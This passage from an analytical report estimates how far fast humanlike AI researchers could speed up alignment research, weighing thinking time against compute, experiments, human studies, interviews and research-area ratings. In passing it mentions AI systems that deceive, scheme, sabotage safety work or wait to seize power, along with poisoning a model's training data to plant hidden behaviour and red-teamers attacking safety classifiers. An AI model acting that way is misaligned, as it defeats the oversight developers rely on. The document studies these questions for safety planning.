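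Even a small need for experiments would greatly reduce the speed-up. Suppose the theorist in the invented 100-day project, which went about 12 times faster at s = 30, also needs an experiment that takes ten days at either speed. The project then takes 110 days at human speed and about 18 days with a fast researcher, so the speed-up falls to about 6. None of these writers measured how theorists spend their time, so we can't tell from their arguments whether thinking takes up 95% of a project at human speed, as in the original example, or 86%, as it does with the experiment added.

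### When more thinking gets nowhere

Work can consist entirely of thinking and still make no progress. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that this often happens to people who try the hardest problems. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she can't make progress on it, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same few months on debate, gets small but tangible results, and stays. Funders can see that Bob is producing something, but no one can easily measure whether it matters. Wentworth believes that this process has filled the field with people working on easy problems.

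A third imaginary newcomer, Carol, notices that tampering with sensors can make a problem undetectable. She briefly wonders whether a solution could work without accurate sensor feedback. Within seconds she realizes she has no idea where to begin, so she goes back to something easier. She may justify this by adding an assumption that removes the difficulty, or by hoping that future AI systems will solve the hard version.

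If Alice thought 15 times faster, she would find out in about a week that she was getting nowhere, so she could try a different approach every week. But if the problem needs an ability she doesn't have, all of those approaches would fail.

Wentworth's account of who does make progress is more encouraging for fast researchers. In his experience, physicists who understand the hard parts of alignment tend to see ways to start on them immediately. He thinks this takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, and after trying to train people himself, he concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. Study is limited by thinking speed, so a fast humanlike researcher with enough talent could get through five years of it in four months. A developer could then copy the trained researcher, so it would need to find that talent only once.

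The evidence for this is weak. Alice, Bob and Carol are illustrations, the claims about physicists rest on Wentworth's own acquaintances, and he says he is assuming that most of the field is working on easy problems. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there were many unexplored approaches to latent knowledge and not much reason to think they were stuck. Still, the process Wentworth describes could easily affect AI researchers. If a laboratory gave more chips to the projects with the most tangible results, it would keep copies of Bob running and shut down copies of Alice.

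### One mind thinking for years

Some alignment proposals rely on people thinking for a very long time. Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for telling an AI how to find the right goal when nobody can state that goal directly. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) offers a precise version, which defines the goal through the decisions of a hypothetical person who has a powerful computer and an enormous amount of time to think. The AI would not have to run this process, only act on its best estimate of the outcome. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to the control problem, but he believed it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

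A fast humanlike researcher could carry out a small part of such a deliberation. People who discuss these ideas sometimes imagine a human who thinks for 10,000 years. This would take about 670 years at 15 working years per calendar year, and about 44 years at 225, the fastest rate in the table of serial speeds. In a few years, a laboratory could get decades or centuries of thought from one such researcher, but not millennia.

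The conclusions might not be good. One critic of indirect normativity worried that people in an idealised environment might become "very twisted" in ways that nobody can predict. Nobody has observed a human thinking about one problem for 200 years, so we don't know how often this would happen. A researcher might also make a small mistake in the first month and build on it for years.

Some questions also need information that thinking alone cannot provide. *On the limits of idealized values* gives examples of people whose values would change if they knew more. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is actually a simple robot without consciousness. Cindy believes in maximising average wellbeing, but would abandon this view if she learned more about its counterintuitive implications. Cindy could discover those implications by thinking, but Alfred could remain wrong about the puppy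 unless he examined it.

Scientists usually rely on other scientists to find their mistakes. Yudkowsky's version of indirect normativity also includes interaction with others, since it asks what people would want if, among other things, they "had grown up farther together". A fast humanlike researcher would do about 15 days' work while waiting one day for a human colleague to answer a question.

The obvious substitute is more AI researchers, but copies that think alike would be poor critics of each other. An example from Christiano and colleagues illustrates this, although they wrote it to make a different point. Suppose the vault's camera has 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. An operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, while an observer of similar ability thinks of 12, 90 and 17, so the observer misses the attack. Ten people who each thought of three at random would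 together cover about 26 of the 100, while ten copies that all thought of the same three would cover only three. One mind with as much time as all ten people could cover 30, but only if it kept coming up with new ideas instead of returning to its favourites.

Developers would have some remedies that human communities lack. For example, they could save a copy of an AI researcher at the start of a project and have that copy review the work later, because it would not be attached to the conclusions. This would catch drift, but not mistakes that the original brought to the project.

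Christiano later suggested a way to avoid a single long train of thought. He imagined a person who can question a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they had the same machine. Each imagined copy of the person thinks only briefly and passes parts of the problem to other copies. This would give each copy less time to drift, but nobody knows whether many short periods of thought can achieve what one long one can. It would also make less use of serial speed.

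### Proofs and arguments

Drift and shared blind spots are much less of a problem when there is a reliable way to check the result. Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, includes logical uncertainty, the problem of how to reason about mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Suppose a fast researcher worked on it alone for ten subjective years and came back with a theorem. If the researcher wrote the proof in a formal language, a computer program could check every step, often within minutes, however strange the researcher's thinking had become. AI systems are also already producing new mathematics, so formal theory is a natural place for fast researchers to begin.

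People would still have to judge whether the theorem is relevant, as with the proof about debate, by reading its definitions and arguing about whether they fit. This is usually much less work than checking the proof.

No program can check informal conceptual work. If an AI researcher wrote a threat model after ten subjective years of thought, it could be a major advance or an elaborate mistake. Human readers would have to find out which, and they are slow and miss errors. Speeding up the AI would therefore shorten the time to a finished document far more than it would shorten the time until anyone could safely rely on it.

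The builder-breaker game is less rigorous than a formal proof but more rigorous than an open-ended essay. Christiano and colleagues seldom make a strategy or counterexample fully precise, but they require that someone could, much as mathematicians leave a proof informal because they expect they could formalise it. The breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. With rules like these, two researchers can often agree on who won a round without collecting any data.

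A successful counterexample is the most dependable result of this kind of work. It shows that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, though not how often the strategy would fail in practice. A strategy that survives attempts to break it is harder to interpret. Christiano and colleagues are looking for one that they can't break despite trying hard, and how reassuring that is depends on who was trying. Fast humanlike researchers could try for a thousand subjective years, which would be much more reassuring than one year of human effort. They could still miss a failure that only a more capable mind would think of, and the strategy has to work on AI systems more capable than they are.

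## What experimental work waits for: training runs, computing power and human participants

Unlike theorists, who can test an idea by arguing about it, empirical researchers have to train a model, question one, or watch people use one, and then wait for the result. The invented interpretability project from the earlier calculations has 70 days of thinking and 30 of waiting. Suppose its goal is to find the internal feature that makes small models flatter their users. The table shows where the waits fall by dividing the 100 days among the project's steps, using figures that are also invented.

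| Step | Thinking now | Waiting now | What the researcher waits for | Duration at s = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea and reading | 12 days | 0 days | Nothing | 0.4 days |
| Code | 20 days | 4 days | Test runs that show whether the code works | 4.7 days |
| Training runs | 3 days | 14 days | Free chips, then the training itself | 14.1 days |
| Evaluation | 5 days | 8 days | The models' answers, and the grading | 8.2 days |
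| Analysis | 18 days | 1 day | Extra measurements | 1.6 days |
| Write-up | 12 days | 3 days | Colleagues' comments | 3.4 days |

Training and evaluation now take 30 of the 100 days. A fast researcher would need 32 days in total and spend 22 of them on training and evaluation. Writing code would also consist mostly of waiting for test runs.

Real projects usually repeat these steps. Researchers revise the code after a disappointing evaluation, and each run depends on the results of the last. If this project had ten rounds, each would include a little over two days of waiting for training and evaluation, in which a researcher at s = 30 could do more than two months' worth of thinking. The researcher would use some of that time to choose the next experiment well, so the project might need six rounds instead of ten. The table leaves out this gain because it uses the same number of rounds at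 any speed.

### What published studies needed

Some alignment experiments need little hardware. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a way to make reasoning models safer by training them on safe answers they wrote themselves. The team ran every experiment on two H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip.

Experiments on pre-training need far more computing power. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to add to a model's training text to plant a hidden behaviour. They trained many models from scratch, the largest with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens, and found that about 250 documents were enough at every model size. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training the largest model takes about 2 × 10²² operations. An H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 590 days. The *ThinkSafe* team's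 two chips would need almost ten months to train this model once, while 500 chips would need about 28 hours. Researchers who think faster would still need the 500 chips and the 28 hours.

A study can also be slow without using many chips at once. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, an agent built a set of ten test problems over ten rounds, starting each round from the best version so far. In each round, other AI agents had up to 24 hours to attempt each problem. If they had used all their time, the ten rounds would have taken ten days, even with all the problems attempted in parallel. But part of that time is the agents' thinking, so faster models would shorten it.

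In a study of a safeguard for one of the most capable AI models available, the longest wait was for people. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built filters, called constitutional classifiers, to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from giving out dangerous information. They invited outsiders to try to break a prototype, and 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it over two months. A faster researcher could have read the attackers' transcripts as they arrived, but could not have made the attackers work faster.

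These four examples do not show what is typical. Better data may be easy to collect. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has authors fill in a checklist that covers the chips and running time used for each experiment, and whether the whole project used more compute than the paper reports. Someone could compile the answers from a few hundred alignment papers.

### How far thinking can replace compute

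Economists use a formula for cases where two inputs can partly replace each other. Here the output Y is the pace of research, K is compute and L is the amount of thinking. Today's amounts of both count as 1:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α measures how much the pace of research currently depends on compute. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and more thinking can keep making up for missing compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, so research speeds up less and less as thinking grows, and its pace can never exceed α^(1/ρ).

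The table below gives that ceiling for equal weights, as calculated in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) by Forethought, a research non-profit. The last two columns apply the formula to 30 times as much thinking with the same compute.

| ρ | σ | Ceiling at equal weights | Gain if compute has weight 2/3 | Gain if compute has weight 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
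| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | about 6 | 2.0 | 9.6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 2.5 | 12.3 |
| 0 | 1 | none | 3.1 | 15.2 |

The row for ρ = −1 gives the earlier speed-up formula with α as the share of waiting, so that formula assumes thinking is a poor substitute for compute. Higher values of ρ allow for researchers who redesign their experiments.

The weights are estimated from how companies spend their money. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that when a company minimises its costs, the share of its budget spent on an input equals the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, used this reasoning in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) to put the weight of compute at about two-thirds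 for AI companies.

A small alignment project could have a much lower weight. Suppose one researcher costs $15,000 a month and keeps two H100s running constantly, rented at $2.50 an hour each. The chips then cost $3,600 a month, about a fifth of the total. These prices are guesses. At these prices, with 30 times as much thinking, the small project gains three to five times as much as the company, whichever row applies. The gain from fast researchers may therefore depend more on how much compute a kind of work uses today than on the exact elasticity, which economists have mainly argued about.

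### The dispute over a compute ceiling

That argument is about capabilities research, specifically whether AI systems that improve AI software could keep accelerating progress without more chips. Sceptics at Epoch AI argued that the acceleration would last only until compute ran short. Since nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, they borrowed one of 0.7 from a study of US manufacturing. Forethought estimates that this value implies AI software could never improve more than about six times faster than it does today, however many brilliant researchers worked on it.

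Forethought finds a ceiling that low implausible. Economists usually measure σ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while AI researchers might raise that ratio by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also describe additional workers, not workers who think faster. AI researchers can test an idea on a smaller model or stop an experiment once it looks hopeless, and a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of either. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can also run twice as many experiments.

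Estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies eventually find ways of working that suit their new mix of inputs. Forethought suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. In a note it describes as rough, it puts ρ between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. Even so, it gives only a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could bring a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year.

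One reader of the note objected to the formula because it treats today's amounts of labour and compute as balanced. In a world with the same researchers but only a man with an abacus for compute, the same calculation would show that modern chips could speed up AI progress only about fourfold. The reader added that compute for experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and human labour by three or four. Another reader accepted much of this but thought that experiments that must be run one after another would still limit progress somewhat.

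Sceptics reply that small experiments may not be good enough. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate σ, which measures how easily compute and labour substitute for each other. When they treated all compute alike, they got 2.58, which makes the two easy substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company had the compute to run, they got −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more frontier-scale experiments.

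The speedup depends on whether research needs near-frontier experiments, and there is evidence on both sides. The Epoch AI guest post *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a University of Chicago team's review, which found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. But Forethought points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips over the past decade. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet progress has not slowed.

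The data are too weak to settle the value of σ. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, which would make research compute nine times training compute. Assuming the wrong ratio would not change the estimate of σ if the true ratio were constant, since a constant multiple drops out of the calculation, but the estimate could be badly off if the ratio shifted over the years.

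Ho and Whitfill proposed measuring how much research progress depends on compute by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The head of an alignment team could answer the same three questions in an afternoon.

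### Researchers who run on the same chips

AI researchers, unlike human researchers, need chips to think. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI researchers running on a fixed stock of compute, so a 1% improvement in efficiency produces more research from the same chips. The model leaves out experiments, which also need chips.

Suppose the team in the interpretability project has a fixed set of chips, waits only for those chips, and uses 30% of them to run its AI researchers. With 70% of the chips left, 30 days of waiting become 43, and the speed-up falls from 3.1 to 2.2. If developers then halved the computing power the researchers need, the team would give up only 15% of its chips, and the speed-up would recover to about 2.7. Better-chosen experiments could also recover some of the lost speed. A theorist would lose much less speed, because theoretical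 work has almost no experiments waiting for chips.

AI companies already face this trade-off. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. They expect that running these models still costs little compared with staff and experiments, but they know of no public data on the amount.

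Alignment teams also compete with the rest of their company for computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that splits its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. His reference case assumes shares of 50%, 5% and 45%, and any extra chip for safety has to come from one of the other two uses. Anthropic can move compute between uses, since a company filing that Gan quotes describes it as "a single, fungible pool". Demand for that compute has historically exceeded supply. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* warns that supporters of automated safety work need to win backing inside their companies in advance, because they will want the most compute at the same time as everyone else.

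### Is alignment research short of people or of chips?

In an online discussion, Greenblatt said he thought safety research is currently more short of labour than capabilities research is. Another participant could not think of any safety experiment close in size to training a frontier model. If safety experiments are generally that much smaller, each hour of AI researchers' thinking would help alignment more than capabilities, even if companies devoted most of those hours to capabilities.

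Anthropic's claim that it needs frontier models for safety research counts against this. If the company is right, alignment experiments will need more compute with each generation of models, and alignment would lose most of its advantage as AI improves. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to build frontier models, so a record of what its safety experiments used would be stronger evidence than its statement.

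Some safety researchers have wanted more compute than they had. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he said that his alignment team had sometimes struggled for compute. *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the 20% of compute that OpenAI had promised it. That year, Anthropic's interpretability researchers extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet and estimated that finding all of the model's features with their current method would take much more compute than training the model did. But Wen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, see a shortage of people as the bottleneck.

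These statements are compatible if the shortage depends on how many chips a team has. They also weaken the argument from small budgets, because a researcher with two chips will choose questions that two chips can answer. Published safety work may therefore use little compute partly because researchers couldn't get more. Fast researchers would quickly use up the questions that suit small budgets, leaving those that need large models.

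The near-frontier experiments in Whitfill and Wu's second model can be used to estimate how much computing power limits safety research. Suppose safety researchers get 5% of a company's research compute over a given period, and the final training run of its best model takes 10%. They could use their share to repeat half of one such run, or to run 500 experiments at a thousandth of the size. If the chip supply doubles but the compute used for the final training run doubles too, these numbers stay the same. The usefulness of the small experiments depends on whether their findings hold for the full-size model. Souly and colleagues' result on poisoned documents held from 600 million parameters to 13 billion, but they had to train the larger models to learn that.

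Unlike capabilities researchers, alignment teams can often work with a finished model by questioning it, altering its internal features, or training it a little further, all of which take far less compute than building it. So a team might need access to a frontier model but not the compute to train one. This doesn't help with problems that arise during pre-training.

### Studies that wait for people

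Human participants can't get faster the way chips can. How long a human study takes depends on whether researchers can finish sooner by adding people or whether each person has to go through a slow process.

Debate is close to the first case. Khan and colleagues (2024) had AI systems argue over the answers to questions about a story that the judge had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. A single judgement takes minutes or hours, and judges can work at the same time, so a study with more judges finishes sooner. Recruiting and briefing them takes days or weeks, but could go faster with more money and an AI researcher handling the messages. More people could also shorten the two months of attacks on Anthropic's filters, until the organisers ran out of skilled attackers.

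Some effects take time to appear. Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using a chatbot and asked them to use it every day for four weeks, to see how it affected loneliness and dependence. The trial would take four weeks even with 10,000 participants. Researchers who thought a thousand times faster could prepare the study in one morning and analyse it in another, but they would still have to wait four weeks for the data.

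Learning a practical skill takes time as well. Hong and colleagues tested how well 153 novices did laboratory work between June and August 2025, and published the results in February 2026, a little over eight months after testing began. The laboratory work took roughly three of those months, so if fast researchers had done all the analysis and writing in a day or two, the results would have come out in a little over a third of the time. By publication, companies had released newer models than the ones the novices could use. Faster researchers would have shortened the delay, but AI development might have been faster too.

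Calendar time could matter a great deal. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, describes an argument by some researchers and forecasters that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, once AI systems are capable enough to do it. The paper disputes their assumption that AI capability limits progress in alignment. If the forecasters are right about the period, a study as long as Hong and colleagues' laboratory phase would fit into it two to four times in a row, and a year-long trial of chatbot use might not fit at all. Teams could start some of these studies earlier, but only on the models they had at the time.

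### Simulated participants

Researchers could avoid waiting for human participants by replacing them with AI models that imitate them. Results from Khan and colleagues, who tested debate with both human and AI judges, suggest when this works. The AI judges were right 48% of the time without help and 76% after a debate. This improvement of 28 percentage points was the same as for people, so a study with only AI judges would have reached the right conclusion about whether debate helps. But the AI judges were 12 points less accurate than the people in both conditions. If a laboratory had required 80% accuracy before relying on debate, the method would have failed with AI judges even though it passed with people.

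That is a single comparison, using reading-comprehension questions and models from 2023 and 2024. Stronger models would probably be better judges, which might make them worse substitutes for people.

*Aligning Autoresearch* uses human simulators for a less demanding purpose, training research agents to work better with people. Such training takes far more conversations than the team could hold with real researchers. If the simulator is somewhat unrealistic, the agents learn some wrong habits, but people can discover these later in a smaller trial.

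Simulation is least reliable where alignment researchers would most like to use it. Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI system can mislead people about a subject they don't understand. An AI participant trained on much the same text as the system may see through the deception because it knows the subject, or may fall for an argument that any person would find odd. Nobody could tell which without running the trial on people. The chatbot study has a more basic obstacle. A model can produce four weeks of messages in an hour and then fill in a questionnaire about loneliness, but its answers don't measure any person's loneliness. Text simulation also can't show whether a novice learns the manual skills needed to handle laboratory equipment.

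Fast researchers could still use simulated people to prepare for trials with real ones. They could try fifty versions of a questionnaire overnight, drop the ones that confuse the simulated participants, and find mistakes in the analysis code before anyone enrolls. If a human team would have run two failed four-week pilots before its main trial, a team that found the faults in simulation could skip the pilots and finish in four weeks instead of twelve. Once the researchers were fast enough to run the simulations, thinking faster would save no more time, because the main trial would still take four weeks.

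## What researchers estimate in interviews, ratings and forecasts

Nobody has measured how much of a typical research project is thinking and how much is waiting, but people who run experiments for a living have some sense of it. The available estimates come from interviews with them, one writer's ratings of research areas, and forecasts of AI progress. Most concern capabilities research, so how useful they are for alignment depends on the reasons behind them.

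### Thirty copies of every employee

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) is the study closest to the idea of a fast humanlike researcher. In March 2024 the interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that thirty AI copies had replaced each of their colleagues. Each copy has the original's skills, can do anything a person can do with a computer and the internet, and thinks 30 times faster, so the company can do 900 times as much thinking. Its compute for experiments keeps growing at the recent rate, and the copies run on separate, additional chips.

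The interviewers asked how long a past project of at least a month would have taken in this company. They also asked how soon the company would make capabilities progress that would otherwise take several years. The speed-ups in brackets are the normal time divided by the time in this company.

| Researcher | A past project | Three to five years of progress | Ten years of progress or more |
|---|---|---|---|
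| 1 | 1.5 times faster | 3 years in 2 (1.5) | 10 years in 4 or 5 (2 to 2.5); 30 years in 10 (3) |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times faster | 5 years in 1.5 (3.3) | No estimate |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times faster, perhaps much more | No estimate | 60 years in 3 (20) |
| 4 | 10 times faster | 3 years in 0.3 (10) | 10 years in 3 or 4 (2.5 to 3.3) |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1 (3) | 10 years in 1 or 2 (5 to 10) |

Forethought summarizes interviewees' estimates of the overall speedup as 2 to 20 times, although the lowest was 1.5. The interviewees stressed how uncertain they were.

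In the speed-up formula, with s = 30, a project that goes 1.5 times faster is about 34% thought-bound, and one that goes 10 times faster is about 93% thought-bound. Researcher 3 also saw a chance that an eight-month project would take only two to seven days. Thinking 30 times faster would cut eight months to about eight days at best, so the copies would also have to work through the night or divide the project among themselves.

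Most interviewees said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments already queue for chips, so extra thinking would not help enormously. Another listed many things the AI copies could improve, such as the choice of training data, but said that testing each change would still take compute.

Interviewees disagreed most about how much more the AI copies could learn from the same chips. Their estimates of the gain ranged from 5% to five times for bug-free experiments, and from 5% to ten times for running experiments at smaller scales. These figures apply to the experimental part of a project. One interviewee thought that competent researchers already choose experiments almost as well as anyone could. Another suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that the copies would find more of those. An interviewee also warned that extra copies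 might mostly create work for one another, as engineers do when they review each other's code.

People also disagreed about whether the speed-up would last. One interviewee expected the copies to use up the readily available improvements, after which progress would need more compute. Another expected a discovery as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, within three to ten years. This interviewee thought abundant labour would greatly speed up the exploratory research that leads to such discoveries.

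The interviewers asked only about capabilities, and no published study seems to have asked researchers about the same scenario for alignment. The five interviewees might have given higher numbers for alignment, because much alignment work consists of small experiments and fine-tuning. They expected small experiments to speed up more than large ones, since writing the code takes up most of the effort in a small experiment. One said that fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with a little more training, uses a small fraction of a company's compute and is limited more by talent than by chips.

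One of their examples, however, suggests that testing only on small models can mislead researchers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. Alignment researchers helped to develop this method, and copies who tested it only on the smallest models to save compute might have abandoned it.

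The interviews covered five people from the interviewers' own professional networks, so they can't establish an average for the field. Forethought considers the five most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. Their answers still differed more than tenfold, and interviewing sceptics as well would probably have widened the range. The reasons they gave are more useful than their estimates, because others can test whether results from small experiments carry over to large models or how much time bugs take up.

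*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, about how AI might automate AI research and what the risks would be. Compute came up as a limit in 11 interviews, and data in 5. Fifteen interviewees distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI systems can easily produce a lot of both.

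The doubt about AI's ideas applies more to today's agents than to fast humanlike researchers, whose ideas are by definition as good as a good human's. The limit on compute applies to both. Some of the difficulty of choosing between ideas also applies to both, since even experts with decades of experience struggle with it, as one PhD student pointed out. Only 25 of the 182 researchers whom Field and colleagues invited took part, so the study's counts describe people who were willing to talk about automated research.

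### Scores for ten research areas

Jan Wehner compared alignment and capabilities directly. In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, he asked in what order different areas of AI research would become ten times faster because of AI. He chose five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research and scored each from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher score means that AI could speed up the area more easily. He gave the factors these weights:

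- *Feedback quality* (2.5): how easily people can tell success from failure.
- *Compute versus labour* (2.5): whether progress waits for people's work (high) or for chips (low).
- *Insight versus engineering* (1.5): whether the work is routine (high) or creative (low).
- *Task length* (1.0): whether the work consists of short tasks (high) or long ones (low).
- *Economic incentive* (0.5): how much AI companies want to automate the area.
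- *Scheming risk* (0.4): whether a misaligned AI would have little reason to sabotage the work (high) or a strong one (low).
- *Data availability* (0.2): how much published work AI systems can learn from.

Before scoring each area, Wehner skimmed papers from it and read AI-generated reports on its day-to-day work. He also had Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT score every area, and gave his own judgement five-eighths of the weight in the combined results. An area's total is the weighted average of its seven scores. The exercise took him about a week.

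The safety areas average 5.21 and the capabilities areas 6.45. Alignment theory is the lowest of the ten at 4.04. Wehner concluded that most capabilities research would speed up before most safety research. He made an exception for improvements to pre-training algorithms, which depend heavily on compute.

These totals rate how well language-model agents suit each area. Several of the factors concern weaknesses that a fast humanlike researcher would not have, because it would have a good scientist's insight, could stay with a long task, and would not need thousands of published papers to learn from. The compute-versus-labour score comes closer to what would limit such a researcher, so the table ranks the areas by that score. This reading is an inference from Wehner's numbers that he did not draw himself. The last column averages the compute-versus-labour and feedback scores, which he weighted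 equally.

| Area | Side | Wehner's total | Compute versus labour | Feedback quality | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| AI control | Safety | 5.78 | 8.1 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 5.53 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Safety | 5.93 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | 4.76 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
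| Agent scaffolding | Capabilities | 7.35 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| Training and inference efficiency | Capabilities | 7.09 | 5.3 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Post-training | Capabilities | 6.21 | 4.4 | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| Data generation | Capabilities | 6.22 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| Pre-training algorithms | Capabilities | 5.37 | 2.1 | 7.5 | 4.8 |
| *Safety average* | | 5.21 | 8.1 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| *Capabilities average* | | 6.45 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 6.0 |

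AI control covers measures that stop a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Scalable oversight is the search for ways, such as debate, to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Agent scaffolding is the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps.

On compute versus labour, alignment theory moves from last place to first, and every safety area scores above every capabilities area, though scalable oversight is only barely ahead of agent scaffolding. Scalable oversight might deserve a lower score, because trials with human judges can go only as fast as the judges do, and Wehner did not score human bottlenecks. Pre-training algorithms come last, which fits the Forethought interviewees' belief that large experiments would gain least.

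With feedback included, alignment theory drops to sixth. Feedback helps companies train AI agents to do the work, which wouldn't matter for a researcher who already had the skill. It also lets people recognise a good result, which would matter however fast the researcher was. So the right score for a fast humanlike researcher is probably somewhere between the two columns.

Wehner's alignment theory category also includes work that people can check and work that they can't. Carlsmith is more optimistic about automating alignment research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, which includes proofs. If formal proofs alone had a hypothetical feedback score of 7, their average would be 8.5, higher than any area in the table. Threat models and other informal arguments would keep the low feedback score.

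Wehner warns that his conclusions are sensitive to the weights. Capabilities research leads by 1.24 points. The feedback factor adds 1.18 points to that lead, and compute versus labour subtracts 1.05. If the averages are recalculated without the feedback factor, safety scores 5.94 and capabilities 6.02. Making the averages equal by changing only the weight on compute versus labour would require raising it from 2.5 to about 5.4. Someone who accepts the individual scores would therefore need a strong view about one of these two factors to reverse his ranking.

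Made-up weights can show which judgement a conclusion depends on, but not whether that judgement is right. The scores also don't translate into speed-ups, since nothing connects a score of 10 for alignment theory to a project that goes 12 or 20 times faster.

### What readers of the ratings added

One reader of the post thought that task length would become a much bigger obstacle for capabilities research than for alignment. Once an AI system can do most week-long tasks, the natural way to test an improved version is to give it difficult tasks of that length, which takes a long time. Capabilities researchers would have to speed up the tests or find a quicker substitute. For pre-training, they can already measure how well the model predicts text. They also don't need to measure capability when they are only making an existing model cheaper to run.

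By the same reasoning, the natural test in alignment takes even longer. To find out whether a system is behaving well only until it can seize power, someone would have to let it become strong enough to do so. Nobody can responsibly run that test, so alignment researchers already rely on substitutes, many of them short. The reader later decided that this point belonged under feedback quality. A fast humanlike researcher would have to wait for a long test, as for a training run, but the wait would be shorter if the model being tested was also fast.

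Another reader suggested a factor for work in which quantity matters more than quality. For example, many examples of back doors hidden in code can help research on AI control, even if the tricks would fool only amateurs, whereas many mediocre ideas about pre-training help little. Wehner agreed that this factor would favour AI control, dangerous-capability evaluations and data generation, but said it did not change his conclusions. For such work, thirty copies of a researcher thinking at normal speed would be about as useful as one thinking 30 times faster.

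A commenter also questioned the assumption that capabilities research needs less creativity than safety research. Wehner's five capabilities areas all improve the current kind of language model, and none would include the invention of the transformer. Wehner replied that his forecast would become much less relevant if advanced AI came from a different kind of system.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, sorts alignment work by how soon AI will be able to do it, to help plan for a team that does alignment research and advises on funding it. He expects AI to take over nearly all clearly specified technical tasks, such as running a standard set of tests on a new model, by early 2027. He expects strategic judgement, such as deciding which directions the field should pursue, to be the last kind of work that AI takes over.

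The work of turning a vague concern into a precise question falls between these, according to Africa. For example, a researcher might define deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, clearly enough to write a trustworthy test for it. He thinks most of his team's projects are stuck at this stage. He estimates that AI could make researchers about twice as fast at it, with no dramatic improvement before late 2027, but calls the quantitative evidence for this "thin".

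The estimated twofold gain is for an assistant that can suggest formulations but can't judge them. A fast humanlike researcher could do both. At s = 30, six weeks of thinking about how to define a problem would take about a day and a half. Other people would still have to agree that the definition captured what worried them.

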